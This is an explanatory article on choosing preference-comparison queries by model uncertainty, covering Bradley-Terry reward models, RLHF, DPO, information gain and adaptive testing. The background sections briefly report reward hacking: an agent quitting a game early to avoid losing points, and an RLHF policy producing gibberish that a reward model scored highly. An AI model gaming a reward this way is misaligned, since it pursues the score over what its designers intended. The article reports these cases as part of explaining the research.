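# Model uncertainty as a guide to query selection in learning human preferences

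## Learning preferences from comparisons with a limited label budget

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that uses people's choices to build a model of what they want. Usually, a person compares two options, such as two chatbot answers or two clips of a robot moving, and picks the better one. The question is called a query, and the person's answer is called a label. A preference model predicts which of the two options a person will choose. Collecting labels takes time and money, so every project has a label budget, a limit on how many it can collect, and the choice of queries matters. A common rule is to ask where the preference model is least certain, on the assumption that it will learn more from those answers than from ones it could already predict.

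*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested several ways of choosing queries by model uncertainty on a language model, and found that they did no better than choosing queries at random. The lecturers of Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* are more optimistic, telling students that well-chosen comparisons can cut annotation costs by 80%.

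### Why comparisons

The older way to give a machine a goal is to write a formula that awards points, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a household robot. They also list cases where a formula looked sound but the machine found a loophole, such as quitting a game early to avoid losing points. A machine can also learn from demonstrations, but these require a person who can perform the task. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. People only had to recognize which of two short clips looked more like a backflip, without steering the robot's joints themselves.

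Asking for a score out of ten would also avoid the formula, but Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, for text, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, however long the person spent reading.

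### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to something a computer can maximize, most researchers use a rule that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a score s, and makes the chance of choosing A over B depend on the difference between the scores:

P(A over B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the probability that one beats the other.

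The model's predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, and comparisons can never reveal an absolute level of quality. Under the model, a person choosing between two options whose scores differ by 1 will pick the lower-scored one 27% of the time, even if the scores are exactly right.

### From comparisons to a trained system

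A reward model is a preference model that gives each option a score and predicts choices from the difference between scores. For language models, engineers usually take an existing model and add a final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. They then adjust the parameters to make people's choices as probable as possible under the model, by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the labeled pairs, where r is the model's score. If the model gave the chosen response a 73% probability, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. Had the person chosen the other response, the pair would have added 1.31, and training would narrow the gap between the two scores and eventually reverse their order.

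Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model in place of the missing formula. It trains a policy, which selects the actions. For a chatbot, the policy is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible response. The training algorithm generates responses, scores them with the reward model and shifts the policy toward responses that score well. It also subtracts a penalty, weighted by β, that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Without the penalty, the policy can drift toward text that the reward model scores incorrectly, and Gleave and Irving mention earlier work in which the policy ended up producing gibberish that scored highly. Christiano and colleagues ran the whole process at once, with people comparing clips of the policy's new behavior and the reward model learning from those comparisons while the policy kept training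 on its scores.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. They start from a known result about the penalized objective: the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that for r expresses the score through the policy, as β times the log of how much more probable the response has become, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When a person compares two responses to one prompt, that last term is the same on both sides and cancels. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the choice probability of direct preference optimization (DPO):

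P(A over B, given x) = σ( β log( π(A|x) / π₀(A|x) ) − β log( π(B|x) / π₀(B|x) ) )

Direct preference optimization (DPO) models the probability that people choose response A over response B as σ(β log[π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)]), where σ is the logistic function, x is the prompt, π is the policy under training, π₀ is the frozen starting model and β is a scaling constant. Training raises the predicted probability of the choices people made in the labeled pairs, without reinforcement learning. If β is 0.1, a policy that has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B predicts that people choose A about 53% of the time. A DPO model is therefore also a preference model, and an engineer can inspect its predictions for uncertainty in the same way as those of a reward model.

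### The selection loop

Both methods need labeled pairs, but neither specifies which pairs to label. Active learning is the branch of machine learning that studies this choice. For preferences, it works as follows.

1. Assemble candidate queries, for example 10,000 unlabeled pairs of responses.
2. Score every candidate with an acquisition rule, a formula that estimates how much its label would help.
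3. Put the top-scoring query to a person.
4. Record the label.
5. Update the preference model on all the labels so far, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Random selection changes only step 2, drawing queries at random from the same candidates. It is the baseline every acquisition rule has to beat, which is harder than it sounds because a random sample represents the pool proportionally and takes almost no computation.

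Step 5 is easiest to follow in Bayesian terms. Suppose a reader favors either short summaries or long ones, in each case by a score gap of 1. Before the reader answers any queries, the model assigns each possibility a prior probability of 50%. The reader then chooses a short summary over a long one. This choice had a probability of 73% if the reader favors short summaries and 27% if the reader favors long ones. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the matching figure and rescales, which gives a posterior of 73% for short and 27% for long. The posterior serves as the prior for the next query. If the reader chooses the short summary again, the probability for short rises to 88%, but if the reader chooses the long one, it returns to 50%.

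The candidate pairs in step 1 can be chosen from a fixed pool or newly generated. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, considered both options and chose a pool, because text generated by an algorithm at the time would probably have made no sense to a human reader. Language models can now write readable text, but a pool is still convenient for research. Researchers can take a fully labeled dataset, hide the labels and reveal only those that an acquisition rule requests. Gleave and Irving did this, and they warn that it may understate what active learning can do, since newly generated pairs might be more informative than any in the pool.

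The loop as listed requests one label at a time, which real projects can rarely do. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as lasting six weeks, with weekly deliveries, which leaves perhaps five or six chances to re-score the candidates. All the queries in a delivery are chosen before any of their labels are known, and the hundred top-scoring queries may be near-copies of one another, so that the first label makes the other ninety-nine redundant. Lewis and Gale, who selected four news headlines per round, guarded against this crudely by taking two that their model scored just above 50% and two just below.

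### What labels cost

Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work. The total depends heavily on what people are comparing. Contractors for Christiano and colleagues needed three to five seconds per pair of clips, so 100,000 labels would take about three weeks. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of how individuals judge chatbot responses, each judgment took 56 or 57 seconds on average, excluding idle pauses, or about nine months per 100,000. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to compare two long responses to deliberately hard questions about a document. Each comparison took 419 seconds on average, so 100,000 would take five and a half years.

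Prices vary about as much. Lambert estimates that one human preference label in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses $1.30, calculated by dividing an older crowdworker bill by the number of samples it bought. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, reports 10 to 70 cents per pair. At $1.30 each, the 100,000 comparisons would cost $130,000.

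A label from another AI model costs less than a cent, which complicates the case for choosing queries carefully. Banerjee and colleagues spent equal sums on human and AI-made preference data and trained three small language models on each. At every budget where they tried both, up to $1,000, the AI-made data did as well or better. Human data overtook it only on helpfulness, with a budget of $13,000, and only for two of the three models. An AI judge scored the results and may favor data labeled by another AI, though on helpfulness it agreed with two human annotators nearly as often as they agreed with each other. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels have little noise but more systematic bias.

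Optimal experimental design, the statistical field behind most acquisition rules, rests on the assumption that experiments are expensive enough to justify the computation used to choose them, as Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) note in *Optimal experimental design*. Running a large model over thousands of candidates to find a good query is easy to justify when a label costs a dollar or ten dollars, but when a label costs a fraction of a cent, the search may cost more than buying extra labels. The argument for selecting queries is therefore strongest when the labels must come from people.

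### How researchers measure a saving

Researchers test an acquisition rule by training the same model twice, once on queries the rule picked and once on randomly selected queries, and plotting performance against the number of labels. For a reward model, performance usually means accuracy, the share of held-out human choices it predicts correctly. For a trained language model, it is more often the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a reference response.

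The gap between the two learning curves can be measured in accuracy or in labels. The vertical gap at a fixed budget is the gain in accuracy; Gleave and Irving, for instance, gave every method 4,096 labels. The horizontal gap at a fixed accuracy is the number of labels saved. The same result can seem much larger by one measure than the other. In a hypothetical case, random selection reaches 70% accuracy after 4,000 labels, while the rule reaches 70% after 2,000 and 71% after 4,000. The rule halves the number of labels needed to reach 70%, but improves accuracy by only one percentage point at 4,000 labels. Learning curves flatten as labels accumulate, so late in training even a small gain in accuracy can correspond to a large number of labels saved.

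Accuracy also tops out well below 100%, because people disagree about which response is better. When CH-Wang and colleagues had all their annotators judge the same 100 items, agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Near that limit, a one-point gain may be real progress or luck, so careful studies repeat each run with several random seeds.

### Where the idea came from

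The statistics of choosing experiments began in the early twentieth century, when Ronald Fisher and his collaborators worked out how to lay out agricultural trials. In 1943 Abraham Wald formally defined a design's efficiency. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Claude Shannon's measure of information to the experimenter's prior, for cases where the aim is to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* restates this proposal as a rule to run the experiment with the highest expected information about the unknown. In the example of the two kinds of summary, uncertainty is one bit before the query and 0.84 bits after one answer, so that query provides 0.16 bits of information. Huan and colleagues observe that criteria of this kind were largely impractical to compute for decades.

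Machine learning researchers developed similar ideas in the 1990s. In *Query by committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) trained several models on the same data and asked next about the case on which the models disagreed most. One of their test problems was the high-low game, in which a player tries to find a hidden number by asking whether it is above or below a guess. Guessing the middle of the remaining range halves it, so ten such guesses shrink the range about a thousandfold. Random guesses increasingly fall outside this range, where the answer is already known. In the paper's two simple test problems, error fell exponentially with the number of queries when they were selected by disagreement, and much more slowly when they were selected at random.

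Lewis and Gale wanted a method that needed less computation than a committee. They used a single model, requested labels for the cases whose predicted probability was closest to 50%, and called the method uncertainty sampling. On newswire headlines, it reduced the number of labels needed for a given performance by a factor of up to 500. Much of that reduction was due to the rarity of the categories being identified, which made up between 0.07% and 0.5% of the headlines, so a random sample of a few hundred might contain no examples. In comparisons between two responses, either answer is common, so there is no reason to expect savings on that scale.

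Lewis and Gale also saw a weakness in the theory behind query by committee, which assumes that labels contain no noise. In the high-low game, a single answer permanently rules out half the range. But when a person who follows the Bradley-Terry model likes two options almost equally, their next answer may well contradict their last.

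## Model uncertainty, answer noise and the case for asking where the model is unsure

A preference model can predict a 50/50 answer because the person likes both options about equally, or because there are too few labels to show which one they prefer. A good rule for choosing queries has to distinguish these cases, because more labels will leave the prediction at 50% if the person has no preference, while a single answer can change it a lot if the model only lacks labels.

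Model uncertainty is doubt about the model's parameters, which more labels can reduce. Answer noise is the variation in people's answers that even someone who knew the parameters exactly could not predict. Many papers call these epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

### Measuring uncertainty in bits

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If a person chooses A over B with probability p, the entropy of the answer is

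h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is measured in bits. It is 1 bit when two answers are equally likely, 0.84 bits when one has a probability of 73%, 0.29 bits when one has a probability of 95%, and 0 bits when the answer is certain.

A Bayesian preference model has many plausible parameter settings, each with a posterior probability. Call one setting θ, and let p_θ be the chance of choosing A under that setting. The model's overall prediction, p̄, is the average of p_θ over the posterior. With E for that same average, the definitions are:

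- predictive uncertainty: h(p̄), the entropy of the overall prediction
- answer noise: E[h(p_θ)], the entropy that remains, on average, once the parameters are known
- model uncertainty about the query: h(p̄) − E[h(p_θ)], the difference between the two

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard in active learning. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, applies it to the Bradley-Terry model and spells out an assumption behind it, that each option has one fixed score and all the randomness lies in the person's choice. Some researchers put random variation into the scores as well, which pulls every prediction toward 50%.

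What counts as noise therefore depends on the model and on what the researchers record. If two annotators reliably want opposite things, a model that ignores who gave each answer will treat their disagreement as noise, while a model that includes the annotator's identity can predict it. For this reason, *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, recommends collecting more labels when model uncertainty dominates and suggests measuring more about each case when noise dominates.

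### Information gain

Lindley's measure of an experiment, applied to a query, is how much the answer is expected to reduce the entropy of the posterior. Computing it directly is slow. With 10,000 candidate pairs and two possible answers to each, a program would have to work out 20,000 hypothetical posteriors, and the entropy of a posterior over thousands of parameters is hard to compute even once. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided both problems by rearranging the formula. In the rearranged formula, y is the answer and H is the entropy of a distribution.

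1. By definition, information gain = H(θ) − E[H(θ|y)].
2. Entropy is the average of minus the log probability, so the gain equals E[log P(θ|y) − log P(θ)], averaged over parameter settings and the answers they would produce.
3. Bayes' rule says that P(θ|y) / P(θ) = P(y|θ) / P(y). Substituting gives E[log P(y|θ) − log P(y)].
4. Turning the logs back into entropies gives H(y) − E[H(y|θ)], which for a choice between two options is h(p̄) − E[h(p_θ)].

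So the information gain of a query equals the model uncertainty about it. In the earlier example of short and long summaries, the predicted answer has 1 bit of entropy, and the answer has 0.84 bits under either hypothesis. The difference is 0.16 bits, the same information gain as before.

The rearranged formula needs only the current posterior and the entropy of a two-way answer. A program can draw a few hundred parameter settings from the posterior, compute p_θ for each and take the averages. Houlsby and colleagues named the rule Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) because it favors queries on which individual settings give confident but conflicting predictions. They also found a closed-form approximation for Gaussian processes. For neural networks, the members of an ensemble usually replace the posterior draws.

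### Queries that look equally uncertain

Suppose a query pairs two summaries that differ only by a comma. Every plausible setting scores them practically the same and so gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The predictive uncertainty is 1 bit, but all of it is answer noise, so asking the query gains 0 bits of information.

Another query pairs a short summary with a long one. Under half the plausible settings, the reader strongly favors short summaries and picks the short one with probability 0.95, and under the other half that probability is 0.05. The average is again 0.5, so the predictive uncertainty is again 1 bit, but under any one setting the answer is nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.29 bits. The gain is 1 − 0.29, or about 0.71 bits.

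The table adds two more hypothetical queries, one about tone and one about whether to include examples.

| Query | p_θ in each half of the settings | Predictive uncertainty (bits) | Variance of p_θ | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Length | 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Tone | 0.51 and 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Examples | 0.95 and 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.54 |

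Uncertainty sampling depends only on the average prediction p̄, so it cannot distinguish the comma query from the length query. It even ranks the comma query above the examples query, whose average prediction is 0.55.

The variance of the predictions across settings does separate them. Like entropy, the variance of the answer splits into two parts: p̄(1 − p̄) = E[p_θ(1 − p_θ)] + Var(p_θ). For the length query that is 0.25 = 0.0475 + 0.2025, and for the comma query 0.25 = 0.25 + 0. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses this version throughout.

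Variance and information gain usually rank queries similarly. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) explains that the two match only loosely, and mainly when the amount of noise is roughly the same under every setting. If half the settings predict 0.70 and half 0.30, the variance is 0.040 and the gain is 0.12 bits. If half predict 0.99 and half 0.69, the variance falls to 0.023 but the gain rises to 0.15 bits, because the answer has little noise under the settings that predict 0.99.

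Some researchers reject the entropy split altogether. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question both the measures and the idea that the two parts add up. Oddly, information gain is not largest under complete ignorance. If the plausible values of p_θ are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the gain is only 0.28 bits, against a full bit when half the settings give 0 and half give 1. This is a fair objection to using information gain as a measure of ignorance, but it matters less for choosing queries, because 0.28 bits correctly measures how much information one answer is expected to add.

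### How other rules score a query

Query by committee, in its original form, measures disagreement by counting the models' votes. The tone query splits the vote as evenly as the length query, even though its information gain is over two thousand times smaller. Truong's lecture slides, *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, list other ways to score a committee. One is to take the entropy of the committee's average prediction, which amounts to uncertainty sampling. Another is to average each member's divergence from that average prediction, which gives exactly the information gain, with the committee in place of the posterior.

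Expected model change, which Truong also lists, favors the query whose label would shift the parameters most. For a Bradley-Terry model trained by gradient descent, the expected size of the gradient from one label is 2p(1 − p), multiplied by how strongly the score gap responds to the parameters. The comma query rightly scores close to zero, because hardly any change to the parameters would alter the gap. But the rule would keep selecting a comparison between two quite different summaries that a reader is known to like equally. Each new label still produces a large update, even though the updates cancel out over many labels.

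Expected value of information measures how much an answer improves a decision. Suppose serving readers the style they favor is worth 1 and serving the other is worth 0. With no labels, either choice has an expected value of 0.5. After one answer, the system can serve the style the reader chose and be right 73% of the time, so the answer is worth 0.23. If the page only has room for short summaries, the same answer is worth nothing, though it still provides 0.16 bits. Houlsby and colleagues concede that most systems are ultimately built to perform a task, but they point out that performance can be very hard to evaluate and that the task may not be known in advance.

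### Choosing one query at a time

The selection loop is greedy, because it never accepts a smaller gain now for a larger one later. Ideally a project would plan its whole budget at once, but there are more than 10²⁴¹ ways to choose 100 pairs from 10,000. Houlsby and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a feasible time.

Greedy choice can go wrong. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, give an example that amounts to finding out whether two hidden coins match. Looking at both coins answers the question, but looking at only one provides no information about it, so a greedy rule would assign no value to looking at either. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) describes milder cases, in which a modest early gain makes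 larger ones possible later.

Krause and Guestrin also proved that this cannot happen when the answers are independent of one another given the unknowns, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Information then has diminishing returns, meaning that a query adds less when more answers are already in. A greedily chosen set therefore provides at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best set of the same size. No fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless P = NP. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, state a related result for robots that learn from comparisons. By their formula, a greedy sequence three times as long as the best one is guaranteed to gather at least 95% as much information.

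The 63% guarantee covers sets chosen in advance, such as a weekly delivery from a data vendor, as long as the rule scores each query by what it adds to those already chosen. When each choice can depend on earlier answers, noise makes a large difference. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) review the case without noise in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*. Greedy halving finds the true hypothesis among n using at most on the order of log n times as many queries as the best possible plan, and doing much better is NP-hard.

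Golovin and colleagues show that greedy halving can do very badly when answers are noisy. They treat each pattern of wrong answers as a separate hypothesis, so many hypotheses differ only in ways that do not matter. In their example, there are n equally likely hypotheses and n tests, each of which checks for one hypothesis, and the only question is whether the last hypothesis is true. One test is enough to answer it, but greedy halving scores all the tests equally and can use n/2 of them on average. Golovin and colleagues also found cases in which measuring information gain only on the question that matters still takes far more tests than the best plan.

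If each answer has independent noise, repeating a question averages the noise away. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) contrasts this with persistent noise, where the same query always gets the same answer, right or wrong. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that greedily maximizing information gain comes close to the best result even under persistent noise, provided the possible outcomes remain distinct enough. When noise makes them too hard to tell apart, the greedy rule can fail to pick informative tests. This seems most likely to happen when comparing nearly equal responses.

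### The argument in five premises

The case for asking where a preference model is least certain rests on five premises.

1. The model's stated uncertainty tracks where it is wrong. If it makes confident mistakes, the rule will not send queries there.
2. The uncertainty is of the kind that labels can remove.
3. People's answers follow the response model, such as Bradley-Terry. The model uses this assumption to decide how far each answer should move the posterior.
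4. Removing the uncertainty improves whatever the preferences are for, such as a chatbot's responses.
5. The saving in labels exceeds the cost of selecting them, including computation and any extra effort for the people answering.

If all five hold, the rule should beat random selection, but the advantage can disappear if any one fails. Bıyık and colleagues build a version of the fifth into their method by subtracting a penalty from each query's information gain and stopping when no candidate's gain exceeds its penalty.

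### Can labels remove the uncertainty?

The second premise is true by definition for information gain, if the posterior is correct, because the formula subtracts answer noise before ranking the queries. Uncertainty sampling skips this subtraction. The ranking is unaffected when every query is equally noisy, because the same amount would be subtracted from each. But in the Bradley-Terry model, noise is highest when the two options have equal scores, so uncertainty sampling tends to select pairs that are really tied.

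Volume removal, a popular rule for teaching robots by comparison, is a clear case of this. It is designed to rule out as many parameter settings as possible with each answer. For two options, its score is 2p̄(1 − p̄), which ranks queries exactly as uncertainty sampling does. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing a person the same motion twice achieves the highest possible score. They argue that the rule had worked in practice only because imperfect search returned other queries.

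The researchers then compared information gain with volume removal, first with simulated users and then with 15 people using simulators and 12 working with a real robot. Information gain learned faster in all four simulated tasks. Participants rated its queries as easier to answer and preferred the behavior it produced in the two tasks where the researchers checked. These results are all relative to volume removal, however, and simulated users gave only slightly fewer wrong answers to information gain's queries than to random ones.

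Houlsby and colleagues tested the premise more directly, using an artificial dataset with a block of noisy cases on the boundary between two categories. Uncertainty sampling and vote-based query by committee both did poorly on it. On many of the real datasets, uncertainty sampling did as well as information gain, which they took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. Their preference datasets were numerical data converted into comparisons, so they contained no human inconsistency.

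*Decoupled PFNs* (2026) reports the same pattern for neural networks trained to estimate noise separately. Choosing cases by model uncertainty alone beat choosing them by total uncertainty on five datasets. Across the paper's experiments, the advantage was largest where noise was substantial, so information gain should have an advantage in learning human preferences, where noise is high.

The largest measured benefit comes from an experiment that no real project could copy. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, generated images from a model that gave them the exact probability of every category, so they could compute how far a classifier's predictions were from those probabilities. On images from up to 1,000 categories, selecting by that distance raised accuracy 1.6 times as much as selecting by entropy, and it needed 47.8% fewer labels to reach the same mid-range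 performance. On an easy set with three categories, all methods ended up performing equally well. Even on the harder set, a perfect classifier would err only 4% of the time, so some of the benefit probably came from finding confident mistakes rather than from avoiding noise. The experiment assumes the first premise, so its results are an upper limit on what estimated uncertainty can do.

Some uncertainty would also take an impractical number of labels to remove. The tone query involves model uncertainty, since the settings do differ, but telling 51% from 49% with 95% reliability would take nearly 7,000 independent answers. The query's information gain is therefore close to zero.

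In practice a model has to estimate how much of its uncertainty is noise, and the premise is weakest here. *An Isotropic Approach* cites a 2025 finding by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators of model uncertainty perform almost at random once answers contain appreciable noise. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) tested a model on labeling emotions in text, a task on which people often disagree. The model's estimates of answer noise were reasonable, correlating at about 0.5 with how often annotators disagreed about each emotion. But when the same model chose which texts to label, selection by information gain collapsed, while entropy and random selection stayed stable.

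*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several methods mainly on simulated labels without noise, where the option with the higher reward always won. On labels from crowdworkers, none of the methods did better with active selection than with random selection, though none of them fitted those labels well.

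## Models with one unknown number

Query selection is easiest to analyze when the preference model has a single unknown number. Suppose a chatbot's designers want to know how long a user will wait for a better answer, up to 100 seconds. Each query offers a quick answer now or a better one after a stated delay. A consistent user accepts every delay below some threshold and refuses every delay above it.

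### Halving the range

As in the high-low game, the best query is always the middle of the remaining range, so the first is 50 seconds and, if the user accepts, the next is 75. After seven answers the remaining range is 100/128, or about 0.8 seconds. Six answers can't guarantee a range of one second, because they can distinguish only 64 intervals and there are 100. A list of evenly spaced queries, fixed in advance, would need 99. Random queries would need about 200 to bring the average remaining range down to one second, because after n queries it is 2/(n + 2) of the original.

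The same method can show how someone weighs two kinds of error. A program that screens for cancer can miss cases or raise false alarms, and a doctor may know which of two programs is better but be unable to put a number on the trade-off. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) expresses the trade-off as an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. Each angle has one best program, and the doctor's approval of these programs rises up to the angle that matches the doctor's own trade-off and falls beyond it. The doctor compares the best programs at five evenly spaced angles, each with its neighbor, and the algorithm keeps the half of the range around the peak.

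Each halving takes four comparisons, so narrowing the angle to 0.02 radians, about one degree, takes seven rounds, or 28 comparisons. With simulated answers, the algorithm recovered the weights of eight test trade-offs to within 0.01. Hiranandani and colleagues proved that no algorithm can reduce the number of comparisons by more than a constant factor. They allow for wrong answers only when two programs are almost equally good.

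Halving is unreliable when people make other mistakes, because one wrong answer permanently rules out the half of the range that contains the threshold. If every answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, all seven are right only 48% of the time.

### Adding noise with the Rasch model

Educational testing has long dealt with this problem, since students sometimes miss easy questions and guess hard ones. The Rasch model gives a student an ability U and a test item a difficulty d, and makes the chance of a correct answer

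p = σ(U − d)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a test item in place of an opponent, and *Paired Comparisons with Standard Rasch Software* uses it to analyze a chess tournament. For the chatbot, U is the user's patience, d is how much patience the delay requires, and p is the chance that the user accepts the delay. An adaptive test picks each item based on the answers so far.

Fisher information measures how precisely an answer pins down a parameter. For one parameter it is

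I(U) = E[ −∂²/∂U² log P(y|U) ]

where y is the answer. The Rasch model gives a simple result:

1. If the user accepts, the log probability is log p, and its slope with respect to U is 1 − p.
2. If the user refuses, the log probability is log(1 − p), and its slope is −p.
3. Since p itself changes with U at the rate p(1 − p), differentiating either slope again gives −p(1 − p).
4. The Fisher information is therefore p(1 − p), whichever answer the user gives.

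This can be rewritten as 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², so it peaks at p = 0.5.

| Gap between U and d | Chance of accepting | Fisher information | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 79% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 42% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 18% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.010 | 4% |

One answer at 50% gives about as much information as 25 answers at 99%, but a query that misses the user's level by 1 still gives most of the available information.

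Information from independent answers adds up, and the variance of an unbiased estimate cannot be lower than one divided by the total information. After n perfectly matched queries, the standard error is therefore at least 2/√n. Halving the error takes four times as many answers, rather than the one extra answer needed without noise.

Noise also shrinks the advantage over random selection. If the candidate queries are spread evenly from 5 below the user's level to 5 above it, a random query provides 0.099 units of information on average, so matched queries need about 40% as many answers. That is a useful reduction, but much smaller than in the noise-free case, where matched queries need 7 answers and random ones need 200. To cut the number of answers by 80%, the figure Stanford's lecturers give, the candidates would have to extend about 10 either side of the user's level. More than half of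 the random queries would then have answers that were at least 99% certain in advance.

### One round, worked through

Suppose the designers' prior for U is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The best query has difficulty 0, where the model predicts a 50% chance of acceptance, and the user accepts.

The new estimate is the value of U with the highest posterior probability. Newton's method finds it by dividing the slope of the log posterior by its curvature. At U = 0, the prior contributes no slope and the answer contributes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The curvature is 1 from the prior plus 0.25 from the answer. The estimate therefore moves to 0.5/1.25 = 0.40, which is also the difficulty of the next query. If the user refuses that one, the estimate falls to about 0.07.

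The same curvature also gives the remaining uncertainty, through the Laplace approximation. Stanford's *Action*, a chapter of the course's textbook, derives it in three steps:

1. Expand the log posterior around its peak, Û. The slope there is zero, so near the peak the log posterior is roughly a constant minus ½G(U − Û)², where G is the curvature.
2. Take the exponential. The result has the shape of a normal distribution with mean Û and variance 1/G.
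3. For a Rasch model, G is one over the prior variance plus the sum of p(1 − p) over all the answers.

The posterior variance is thus about one divided by the total information, including the prior's. After one answer it is 1/1.25 = 0.80, and after two it is about 0.67. The prior contributes as much information as four matched answers. A standard error of 0.2 requires total information of 25, or 96 matched answers in addition to the prior.

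The approximation is reliable only if the posterior has a single peak, as it does here because the log posterior curves downward everywhere. The exact posterior after one acceptance has a mean of 0.41 and a variance of 0.83, so the approximation slightly understates the variance.

### When uncertainty sampling is enough

The Rasch model makes every answer depend on U to the same degree, so it has no equivalent of the comma query, whose answer gives no information about the parameters. Candidate queries differ only in p, and both p(1 − p) and predictive uncertainty are highest at p = 0.5.

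Maximizing information gain leads to almost the same choice. When the posterior is fairly narrow, the gain from a query is roughly proportional to p(1 − p) times the posterior variance of U, and that variance is the same for every candidate. So the advice in Stanford's lectures to "measure where uncertainty is highest" is sound for this model, but it needs more care in models where queries depend on different unknowns.

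Even with one unknown number, a poor early estimate leads to less informative queries. Suppose the user's true level is 3. The first query, at 0, has a 95% chance of acceptance and provides only 18% of the maximum information. Five acceptances in a row raise the estimate to about 1.5, where a query provides only 60% of the maximum. A rule that uses only the estimate treats a starting guess of 0 the same as a 0 based on a hundred answers. With a single user, further answers correct the error fairly quickly, but it can last longer when many items have unknown scores.

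### Ranking many items

Some schools grade essays by having assessors repeatedly pick the better of two. A Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into one score per essay. The adaptive version pairs essays with similar estimated scores because p(1 − p) is highest for such pairs, where p is the estimated probability that one essay beats the other.

*Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments* (2022) explains how early results can make it inefficient to pair essays with similar scores. A weak essay that first meets other weak essays may win several comparisons and get a high score. The rule then pairs it with strong essays, to which it predictably loses, so each comparison adds little information and its score falls slowly. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2020), in *Adaptive Pairwise Comparison for Educational Measurement*, account for uncertainty in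 the scores. Their rule picks the essay with the largest standard error and draws its opponent at random, favoring similar scores more strongly as that error shrinks.

Adaptive pairing can also make the scores look more reliable than they are. Examiners often stop when a reliability statistic, which estimates how much of the spread in scores is real, reaches a target. With few comparisons, adaptive pairing exaggerates the spread and lowers the standard errors, and both raise the statistic. *Text Mining* cites a 2015 finding by Bramley that a true reliability of 0.70 can appear as 0.95. In such cases the model's stated uncertainty does not track its errors, and examiners who trust the statistic may stop too early.

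The usual remedies add randomness, which requires more comparisons. *Text Mining* instead starts by pairing essays with similar wording and gradually shifts to choosing pairs by Fisher information. In simulations, this reduced both the number of judgments needed and the inflation. When fitting the model, researchers often add a penalty that keeps estimated scores from becoming extreme. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, show that the most common penalty can substantially bias the scores when the pairing is adaptive.

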